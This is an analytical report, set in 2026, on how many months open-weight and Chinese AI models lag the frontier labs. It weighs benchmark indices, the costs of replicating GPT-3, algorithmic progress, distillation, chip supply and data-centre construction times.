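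scaling01 prefers the ECI because tasks for agents and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the other index. Moonshot's model is strong at exactly these. It was much weaker at mathematics, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath. It was also weaker at hacking: in a joint preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. The Artificial Analysis index is a reasonable guide for a company choosing a programming assistant, but it is a poor basis for the claim that China has caught up in general.

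Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *On Kimi K3*, on the blog thezvi. He estimated the overall lag at four months or more, with six months as his best guess, and thought K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

A third index gives an answer in between. Sebastian Raschka tracks open-weight models on a single fixed version of another Artificial Analysis index, so that changes in the tests cannot distort the comparison. He counts from the day the weights become public. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his results, gives these lags:

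| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

K3's 95 days start from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in late April 2026. About ten of those days passed between Moonshot's announcement and the release of the weights.

The lag is shortest on the day a model is released and grows until the next one arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when it came out. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but was 93 days behind. Studies that average the lag over every day of a period therefore tend to report longer lags than studies that measure it only on release days.

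### Models that the leaders hold back

All of these measurements start from the day a leading model became public, but its developer had it earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected outsiders could use it from 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview, became public on 9 June. From Mythos Preview's scores on other tests, scaling01 estimates its ECI at about 161, close to Fable 5's.

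Mythos Preview did not affect Kimi K3's lag, because K3 had not reached its level, but it does affect the lag of models that have. On Raschka's index Kimi K3.1 Pro has passed Fable 5, and its lags imply that it came out in early November. That is about five months after the public release of Fable 5, seven months after the limited launch of Mythos Preview, and more than eight months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Five months is the relevant figure for what customers can buy, but eight months is closer to the right figure for how far one country's labs are ahead of another's.

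It is also faster than scaling01 expected. scaling01 extended the ECI trends of July 2026 and predicted that Moonshot would reach the level of Mythos Preview in late December, and that Chinese models as a group would not do so until March 2027. The comparison is an imperfect test of the forecast because Raschka uses a different index, on which K3 had already looked closer to the leaders than it did on the ECI.

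Followers also delay releasing finished models. If Moonshot also finishes its models months before release, the delays partly cancel out, and the true lag is longer than the gap between releases only by the difference between them. scaling01 suspects American labs wait longer because they do more safety testing, and suggests this could add about a month to the lag. Neither side publishes when it finished its models, so the correction is a guess.

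## How much time does earlier research save?

Meta released OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, 23 months after the original, but the work took much less time. Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta had a trained model 78 days after starting, including 33 days of training. Meta published the paper about four months later, so it seems to have started more than sixteen months after GPT-3 appeared. Earlier research can shorten the wait before a follower starts, shorten the work that comes after, and reduce the compute the follower needs.

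| What the follower gains | Calendar time saved | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that a result is possible | Often months, because the follower starts sooner | Little |
| Published methods | Some, through fewer experiments | Yes, in experiments and in the final run |
| Open software | Some, through less engineering | A little, through higher utilisation |
| Experienced staff | Yes | Some, through fewer failed runs |
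| Algorithmic progress | Only if the lab uses it to shorten the run | Probably several-fold a year |
| Distillation | Probably months | Probably several-fold |

The rows overlap. For example, algorithmic progress is the combined effect of better methods and data across the field, so it includes many published methods.

### The cost of copying GPT-3

Rethink Priorities estimated what each developer spent on compute, with 90 per cent intervals, and how many people were in the core team.

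| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total compute cost, with trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run became about seven times cheaper. Newer chips probably account for most of this, because the NVIDIA A100s that Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's V100s. Everything else made the run only 1.2 times cheaper if Meta got the full sixfold gain, or 2.4 times cheaper if it got a threefold gain. The cost estimates are too rough to show which is closer.

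Excluding the final run, experiments and failed attempts cost $37 million for GPT-3 and $4.3 million for OPT-175B. Copying should save the most on this part, because Meta already knew which design worked. But better chips also make experiments cheaper. If hardware improved sixfold, the saving left to attribute to copying would again be small, a factor of about 1.4.

Cottier thinks the team was smaller because researchers had published more of what they knew and released more of their software, which made the engineering easier. Better chips are a less likely reason. He estimates that the core team still needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters, including finding faults at that scale.

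Experience can also replace some compute. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $10 million for compute in 2022 could have replicated GPT-3 with about four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. A developer with only $2 million could have afforded very few failed runs and would have needed staff and chips that only the top three to seven labs had.

Meta also used more compute than necessary because it copied GPT-3's design so closely. In 2022, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers should train smaller models on more text. Following that advice would have cut the compute for a GPT-3 equivalent to about a third, but Meta kept GPT-3's size.

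### Why rivals did not follow sooner

Cottier ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 and expertise as the second biggest. In an average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 81. The comparison leaves out the difficulty of finding the right people. Data and ideas were not serious obstacles, because text was cheap to collect and researchers had already published most of the important findings.

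He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped followers up, then compute that someone else paid for, then open software for training large models. The sponsors of compute included French research agencies, which provided €3 million for training BLOOM, and the cloud company CoreWeave, which gave EleutherAI free use of its chips.

Publicity matters because a lab has to decide that a project is worth the money before starting it. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's view, they were slower because they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improve with size. A DeepMind researcher told him that the lab had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 led the organisation to push harder.

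Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how models improve with scale, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to make either discovery. His 90 per cent interval runs from 1 to 18 months.

He also estimated how far GPT-3 was ahead of expectations, which gives a longer figure of 11 months. This is a weighted average of three guesses. The average trend in training compute would have reached GPT-3's level 25 months later, the trend for unusually large models only 2 months later, and one researcher thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs forward by about a year:

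0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The guesses vary so much that averaging them adds little precision. It is plausible that earlier research saves six months to a year. Nearly all of the benefit is in calendar time rather than money, since knowing that GPT-3 worked did not make the next model much cheaper to train.

A lab that follows can use whatever others have released. The leading lab keeps its model private, but other groups publish datasets, smaller models, training software and engineering details that together supply much of what the leader withheld. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade. For example, OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3, so other researchers had to work out how to train models of that size efficiently. They built their solution into NVIDIA's open Megatron-LM software, which Meta, EleutherAI and the BLOOM team all used. Such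 software mostly saves engineering time, and a lab that uses it still has to pay for the training run.

Later breakthroughs spread in a similar way. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months, and several labs had reasoning models within months of o1. Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has done something, others know it is possible and put much more effort into it. But even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need a new training run, which he supposes might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai also still use far more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed their need to find out what works.

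### How fast methods improve

Earlier research saves compute mainly through algorithmic progress. The estimate of the longest sensible training run used a rate of threefold a year, meaning the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. Other estimates of the yearly rate range from about twofold to sixtyfold.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, after restricting the data to open models to remove the effects of competition and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study.

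Comparing the training compute of different models directly tends to give higher estimates. The researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measures how fast the requirement fell. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its 60× figure this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets a median of about 10×, but individual comparisons range from 2× to 400×, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

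The main weakness of each trend line is that it is based on only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gap reflected one month of normal progress, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, every year. More likely, xAI used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI did.

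*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho adds that his answer might change from one day to the next. The interval includes most of the other estimates and is a better input for a forecast than any single number.

What matters to a follower is how much compute a later start saves:

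saving = r^(t/12)

Here r is the yearly rate and t is the delay in months. A follower that starts six months after the leader needs 1.7 times less compute if r is 3, 3.2 times less if r is 10, and 7 times less if r is 50. It can use the saving to train for less time, rent fewer chips or build a better model. Frontier training runs have been getting longer, so the leading labs, at least, do not seem to have used the saving to shorten training.

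A follower also benefits only from the improvements it can adopt. New architectures are probably a small part of the total. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly rate would imply a millionfold saving between them. Yet Ho points out that their designs are not very different, and he thinks better data account for much of the gain. A follower can read about an architecture in a paper, but it usually has to make or buy the data itself.

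Another part of the gain may come from old methods that work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training small models of different designs. The Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, of which the switch to the Transformer makes up 72 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

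If this is right, labs got much of their measured progress by using a few well-known methods with more compute, and a follower with little compute gains less than the usual rates suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have given only a twentyfold gain over a decade, compared with a 32-fold gain from better hardware. However, no experiment used more than 10^18 FLOP, so the result for large models is a very long extrapolation.

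Some improvements also stay private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effect of scale from the effects of methods that all developers share and methods that belong to one developer. It finds that shared and private methods are about equally important for making models more efficient. Both make less difference at the frontier than below it, where they let developers build small, cheap models that do what only large ones could do before.

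### Meta and Magic

Meta's recipe for Muse Spark needed less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick's did. The two models came out a year apart, so the gain is consistent with the tenfold rate. However, Llama 4 was a weak starting point, and part of the gain probably came from catching up with methods that other labs already used.

A comparison with Moonshot's Kimi K2 supports this. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts Muse Spark's gain over K2 at 3.3-fold and Kimi K3's at 2.5-fold. K2 came out in July 2025, nine months before Muse Spark and a year before K3, so the gains work out to about 5-fold and 2.5-fold a year. Meta measured its tenfold figure on small models, so the gain at full size may differ, and the saving took nine months of work.

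Magic, a start-up working on coding models, has saved far more compute. It matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations, for roughly $0.5 million. As a test, it measured how well each model predicts text that Magic had kept out of its own training data. It avoided the tokenizer problem that complicates OpenAI's perplexity chart by dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens:

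bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) / number of bytes

Magic's model and V4 Pro both scored 0.202 on private computer code, where a lower score is better, as with perplexity. Magic's model used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as much as GPT-3, and V4 Pro used 9.7 × 10^24, about 60 times as much as Magic's model. Magic gives a factor of about 50, based on a curve fitted through several of its own models.

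The saving varies with the text, from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 45-fold on research papers as a whole and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic chose training data that favours software and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport.

The two models predict text equally well, but that does not make them equally useful. After brief reinforcement learning, Magic's model solved 31 per cent of 400 hard competition mathematics problems, against 65 per cent for V4 Pro. DeepSeek presumably did far more reinforcement learning, so this is not a clean comparison of the base models. A second Magic model, pretrained with ten times as much compute as the first but about a sixth as much as V4 Pro, reached 72 per cent. For mathematical ability, the evidence therefore supports a sixfold reduction in pretraining compute better than a fiftyfold one.

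These savings took Magic a long time to find. In late 2024, its first attempts at large training runs kept failing. It then combined tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. To test each change, it trained three models across a hundredfold range of compute and kept the change only if the trend suggested it would help at full size. Many ideas that improved tiny models did not improve big ones. By September 2026, almost two years later, Magic had not released the model. Research can make up for some of a lab's shortage of chips, but it also takes time.

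### A small team using published methods

Arcee, an American company with about 30 employees, relied much more on other people's research. It built Trinity Large with Prime Intellect, which managed the chips, and DatologyAI, which prepared the data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training it took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40 per cent of the compute of DeepSeek-V3.

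The mixture-of-experts design follows DeepSeek's. The arrangement of the attention layers, the optimiser and most of the training software also come from published work. Arcee's partners added some work of their own, including a new way to mix long documents during training. DatologyAI also produced more than 8 trillion tokens of artificial text, mostly by having models rephrase good web pages.

Even so, the first few runs failed. The model sent more and more tokens to some experts and too few to others, and it stopped improving. The team tried several fixes, but each helped only for a while. With little time left, it made six changes at once. One was a new rule for balancing the experts, which the team had tested only briefly at very small scale. Another was a penalty on uneven use of experts that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi had already described. The next run worked, but the team had no time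 to find out which changes had fixed the problem. It could draw on published methods, but it still had to find a combination that worked on its own model.

Pretraining took 33 days on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 chips. VentureBeat reported that the run cost about $20 million, but according to Lockwood that sum covered four models over six months, including salaries and data. Lockwood's version is more plausible because the run used about 1.6 million chip-hours, so $20 million would mean over $12 an hour per chip, about six times the rate assumed earlier for H100s.

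Six months is very fast for so small a company, but Trinity Large was not a frontier model. Its base model was competitive with the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5. The version Arcee released had only light post-training, because pretraining had used most of the time on the cluster. It scored 63 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while DeepSeek's year-old R1 had scored 71.5. Arcee is good evidence that a small team can now build a strong base model within half a year, largely from public methods, but not that the same team could have reached the frontier in that time.

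### What distillation can save

Arcee also trained Trinity Large on instructions written by stronger models, a form of distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions or tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model on them. This can replace a lot of slow work by human experts.

Distillation can save a very large share of the compute for a narrow purpose. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the ability of Google's BERT with 3 per cent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. For broad ability, Ho thinks distillation reduces compute several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but it also had other improvements, so distillation must account for only part of that saving.

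Distillation also works less well when the new model is much smaller. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from R1:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

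The smaller models kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but lost much of its ability in science. A follower that looked only at scores on the MATH benchmark would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had copied.

Distillation data are cheap. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. *What I learned this week* (Dwarkesh, 2025) uses a price of $25 per million tokens. At that price, 100 billion tokens cost $2.5 million, less than 2 per cent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

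### How much of the followers' speed is distillation?

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reported that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Earlier, after the release of Kimi K3 in July, the ministry had denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The claim that distillation is common is compatible with that denial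 but doesn't help verify it.

Sources disagree more sharply about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design (NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*). Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. The documents are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but they mostly cover smaller models and contain little about the best ones.

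Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1. The base models behind them, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, came out seven months apart. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed tenfold a year, seven months of it would explain roughly a 3.8-fold saving, leaving a factor of about 2.6. Distillation, DeepSeek's careful engineering or an error in the guess for o1 could account for the rest. DeepSeek has said that it collected V3's training data from the web and did not intentionally use text generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

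The case that distillation mattered is weaker for Kimi K3. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed relatively little at most, and that Moonshot succeeded by scaling up known methods in data, algorithms and training tasks. K3's strong results are hard to get from copied answers alone, because models usually learn long tasks through a lot of trial and error. A follower has to build its own practice tasks and pay for its own reinforcement learning.

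Microsoft AI avoided distillation when it built its own models, and Z.ai reached the frontier before Microsoft did, with far less money. We would expect this if distillation saved a lot of time, but the comparison is weak evidence because Microsoft had less reason to hurry.

Ho's estimate of a several-fold saving can be turned into time by asking how long a follower would otherwise need to make up the same factor:

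months saved = 12 × ln f / ln(r × c)

Here f is the compute saving from distillation, r is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress and c is the yearly growth in the follower's training compute. If f is between 3 and 5, r is between 3 and 10, and the follower's compute grows fivefold a year, like that of the largest models, distillation saves between three and seven months. It would save more if export controls slowed the growth of the follower's compute.

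This is about as long as the lag on the ECI, so Chinese labs might be up to twice as far behind without distillation. That is probably near the upper end, because it assumes they get the full several-fold saving across all abilities. Distillation may well be the largest single saving for some followers, but it is unlikely to explain most of their speed. They needed their own chips, engineers and reinforcement learning to get close enough for a few months to matter.

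The leading labs can make distillation harder. Many already hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, but Dwarkesh doubts that this will work for long. A user can ask the model to write out its reasoning as part of the answer, and the lab cannot hide what an agent does when it edits files on the user's computer. Keeping the strongest models private, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, gives followers nothing to copy, but the lab loses most of the sales.

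## How much time does more compute save?

Extra chips shorten the parts of a project that wait for computation, mainly the final run and the experiments before it. Suppose a project takes 12 months, including three for the final run. Doubling the chips for that run alone would at best halve its length, saving six weeks. Even with unlimited chips for the run, the other nine months of work would remain.

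The saving grows if the experiments also run faster. Suppose four of the other nine months are spent waiting for experiments to finish, and five on work that does not depend on chips, such as deciding what to try next, writing software, cleaning data and waiting for outside testers. This split is only an illustration, because labs rarely publish such a breakdown.

| Chips available | Final run | Experiments | Other work | Total |
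|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| Double, for the final run only | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 10.5 |
| Double, for the run and the experiments | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Ten times, for both | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Half, for both | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |

The total cannot fall below five months, so each further doubling of the chips saves less time than the one before. Halving the chips adds seven months here, twice the three and a half months that doubling them saves.

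The table is calculated as if doubling the number of chips always halved the time needed for the same work. When experiments have to happen in order, extra chips help only if they make each experiment faster.

Work after the training run takes time even at a company with many chips. Elon Musk confirmed in late May 2026 that the base model for Grok 4.5 had finished training, and the model entered private testing on 28 June, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026). It launched on 8 July, about six weeks after the base model was ready. CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that SpaceXAI had trained it on tens of thousands of NVIDIA GB300 chips. Further training, which more chips might have shortened, took up some of those six weeks.

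Additional chips would have saved less time on Grok 4.8. In November, Musk wrote that engineers had rewritten all the reinforcement learning software, which "took some extra time", and that the fine-tuning examples had needed a lot of cleaning (The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*).

### The limit on parallel training

The final run may not shrink by half either, because updates to the model have to happen in order. The simplest way to use more chips is to make each batch larger and divide it among them. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of which adjustment will reduce the error, so the model needs fewer updates. But once the estimate is good enough, adding more text to the batch barely improves it.

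McCandlish and colleagues developed a model of this trade-off between speed and efficiency in 2018, as *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024) recounts. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) defines the limit, known as the critical batch size, as the point beyond which a larger batch gives a significantly worse model for the same amount of text.

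Well below the limit, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates. Above it, the lab has to train on more text to reach the same quality. If a doubled batch requires 50 per cent more text, the number of updates falls by only a quarter (1.5 / 2 = 0.75). That would shorten a three-month run by about three weeks instead of six, and the run would use 50 per cent more chip-hours.

The limit depends mainly on how much text the model trains on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to experiments:

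critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

D is the total number of training tokens, and the limit is the number of tokens per batch. For 152 billion training tokens, the largest amount in that paper, the limit is about 4 million. For the 30 trillion tokens of Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, it would be about 50 million, but Microsoft AI used batches of about 134 million.

The calculation suggests that some large runs are already close to the limit or past it, so doubling their chips would not halve the training time. But it extends the formula to a run about 200 times larger than any in the paper. Even if the result is right, Microsoft didn't necessarily make a mistake, because a lab may accept some waste to finish sooner.

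The formula also implies that larger runs need more updates, even at the largest efficient batch. Doubling the training text raises the critical batch size by only 39 per cent, so the number of updates grows by about 44 per cent. A lab that doubles both its chips and its text may therefore need a longer run.

The critical batch size also rises during training, because, as Kaplan and colleagues found, it grows as the model's error falls. This is a reason to start with small batches and enlarge them later, as Meta did for its largest Llama 3 model. Extra chips are therefore least useful early in the run.

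Labs may train repeatedly on the same text more often if they run short of new material. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best batch size for this is smaller than in ordinary pretraining. In one experiment, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a pool of 1 billion tokens, a small batch on fewer GPUs could give a better model than a large batch on more GPUs, even with limited time. The experiment is tiny by frontier standards, and most pretraining is still planned around a single pass over the data.

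### How long it takes to get more chips

Extra chips take time to acquire. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that renting up to a few thousand GPUs takes almost no time, while buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Hundreds of thousands often require a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and deploying it.

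A data centre ordered at the start of a 12-month project would therefore not be ready in time. The lab has to rent compute, use chips it already has, or have started building earlier.

Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the growth of labs' computing power. The largest sites show no sign of a slowdown yet. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is only a partial test, because the prediction was about a lab's total computing power, and companies planned many of these sites well before they opened.

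SpaceX is the best-known exception to the usual build times. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, reports that the first cluster of its Colossus data centre in Memphis came online in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91. The prospectus gives a benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt site on undeveloped land.

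The building was already standing when the first count began. Colossus occupies a former Electrolux factory, and xAI had been told to expect 24 months, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The prospectus summary mentions the reused factory but doesn't give a start date for either count or describe what was on the Colossus II site at the start.

For comparison, Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Financial Times reporting, covers the Chinese city of Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a site in Inner Mongolia by satellite. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range for very large sites.

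| Site | Starting point | Time until operation |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first cluster | Existing factory shell | 122 days |
| Colossus II, first cluster | Not stated | 91 days |
| SpaceX's industry benchmark, 100 megawatts | Undeveloped land | About 2 years |
| Ulanqab | New construction | 12 to 18 months |
| Typical American site | New construction | 18 to 24 months |
| Huawei Horinger, first building | Land clearing | 20 months |
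| Very large sites tracked by Epoch AI | Start of construction | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years |

It is fairer to compare the first Colossus cluster's 122 days with the time needed to fit out a finished building, because the two-year figure includes construction. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates, it assumes 150 days from the completion of the roof to first operation, or longer if the power or cooling is late. Colossus took about a fifth less time than that. This comparison may understate the cluster's speed, because an old factory needs new power and cooling, and few projects install 100,000 GPUs at once.

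### Did fast construction produce a fast model?

The first Colossus probably saved xAI time. Epoch AI dates the site's first 100,000 GPUs to September 2024, and ten months later xAI released Grok 4, the model with which it reached the frontier after 28 months. If the site had taken two years to build, xAI could not have trained Grok 4 there. The time saved is hard to estimate because xAI might have rented chips elsewhere. It had tried to train Grok 3 on Oracle's cloud before deciding to get its own chips.

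SpaceX argues in its prospectus that owning its data centres helps it develop models faster. It points out that Grok reached the frontier on GPQA Diamond within two years of its first release, which it says is faster than other leading developers have reported. But DeepSeek took only 14 months to get from its first model to R1, and it trained R1's base model on 2,048 chips.

Grok 5 is a harder test of whether more compute saves time. In November 2025, Musk said it would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, after several earlier delays (Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*). Colossus II was meant to be ready by then. In 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the cluster to be training large models at full scale in early 2026, if xAI could raise the money for the chips (*xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*).

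SpaceX's original filing of 20 May 2026 described Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company released other models first, including Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August (SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Grok 5 was still unreleased on 10 November, when Musk said it should surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). If that forecast is right, Grok 5 will be at least nine months later than Musk promised in 2025.

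A shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. If SpaceX had badly needed those chips for its next model, it would probably have kept them, although the rent is high enough to leave some doubt.

Grok 5 therefore shows that fast construction does not guarantee a fast release, but not that the speed was useless. If Colossus II had been started in 2025 and taken two years to build, it would not have opened until 2027. The company also returned to the frontier with Grok 4.6 before finishing Grok 5, so a lab whose flagship is late has not necessarily stalled.

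Large budgets had also seemed to produce little at other companies. In May, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) judged that only five companies had been able to spend enough to build a leading model, and that three of them were getting poor results for the money. It said there was no obvious reason to expect a leading model from Meta. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 brought Meta close to the leaders. Meta's money and chips did not bring quick success, but they let it rebuild its programme and try again.

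### What happens when chips are scarce

Losing access to compute could slow a lab's releases. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, each six months apart. It rents its training chips and prefers overseas providers. According to an anonymous source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to those providers. The source estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027.

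The threat comes from an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. With that much computing power, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would have taken about five months instead of 54 days. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

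The invented 12-month project gives a rough idea of how severe a chip shortage would double the gap. Seven of its 12 months depend on chips. If the same share of Moonshot's six-month cycle does, three and a half months depend on chips and the other two and a half do not. For the cycle to reach 12 months, the chip-dependent part would have to grow to nine and a half months, which would happen if Moonshot had only about 37 per cent of its present chips. Moonshot's forecast is therefore plausible if the company gets most of its computing power overseas.

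It is still a forecast, and it concerns the gap between releases rather than project time. Moonshot could also respond by training a smaller model, and it is already pursuing renting compute in Europe and using Chinese chips.

Z.ai is already late with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026, but the delay does not show the effect of the new chip rule alone. One of The Business Times' sources attributed part of the delay to American labs' safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these safeguards affect such intermediate releases sooner, because those releases depend more on post-training. He expects chip limits to matter most for the large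 pretraining runs behind flagship models.

China is short of chips to put in its data centres, although those in Ulanqab go up faster than American ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site at 7 per cent of Colossus II's. Horinger reached the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026, about what the world's largest AI data centre had two years earlier. NVIDIA's latest chips also do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as Horinger's, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

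A run as large as Grok 4's would take about six months on the whole Horinger site at 40 per cent utilisation, according to the run-length formula. The same formula gives 13 days for Colossus II, which has about 14 times the capacity. The limit on batch size would probably make a real run at Colossus II much longer than that, so it would be less than 14 times as fast as the run at Horinger.

The difference between finished models has been smaller still. Ho notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet leading Chinese models have recently trailed by months. A week before Kimi K3 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs had too little compute to truly reach the frontier. Its founder, Dylan Patel, then credited Moonshot's small team with making up for much of the deficit through good research, but added that Chinese companies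 could easily rent GPUs abroad (The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). K3 is therefore weak evidence of what Moonshot could do without GPUs rented abroad.

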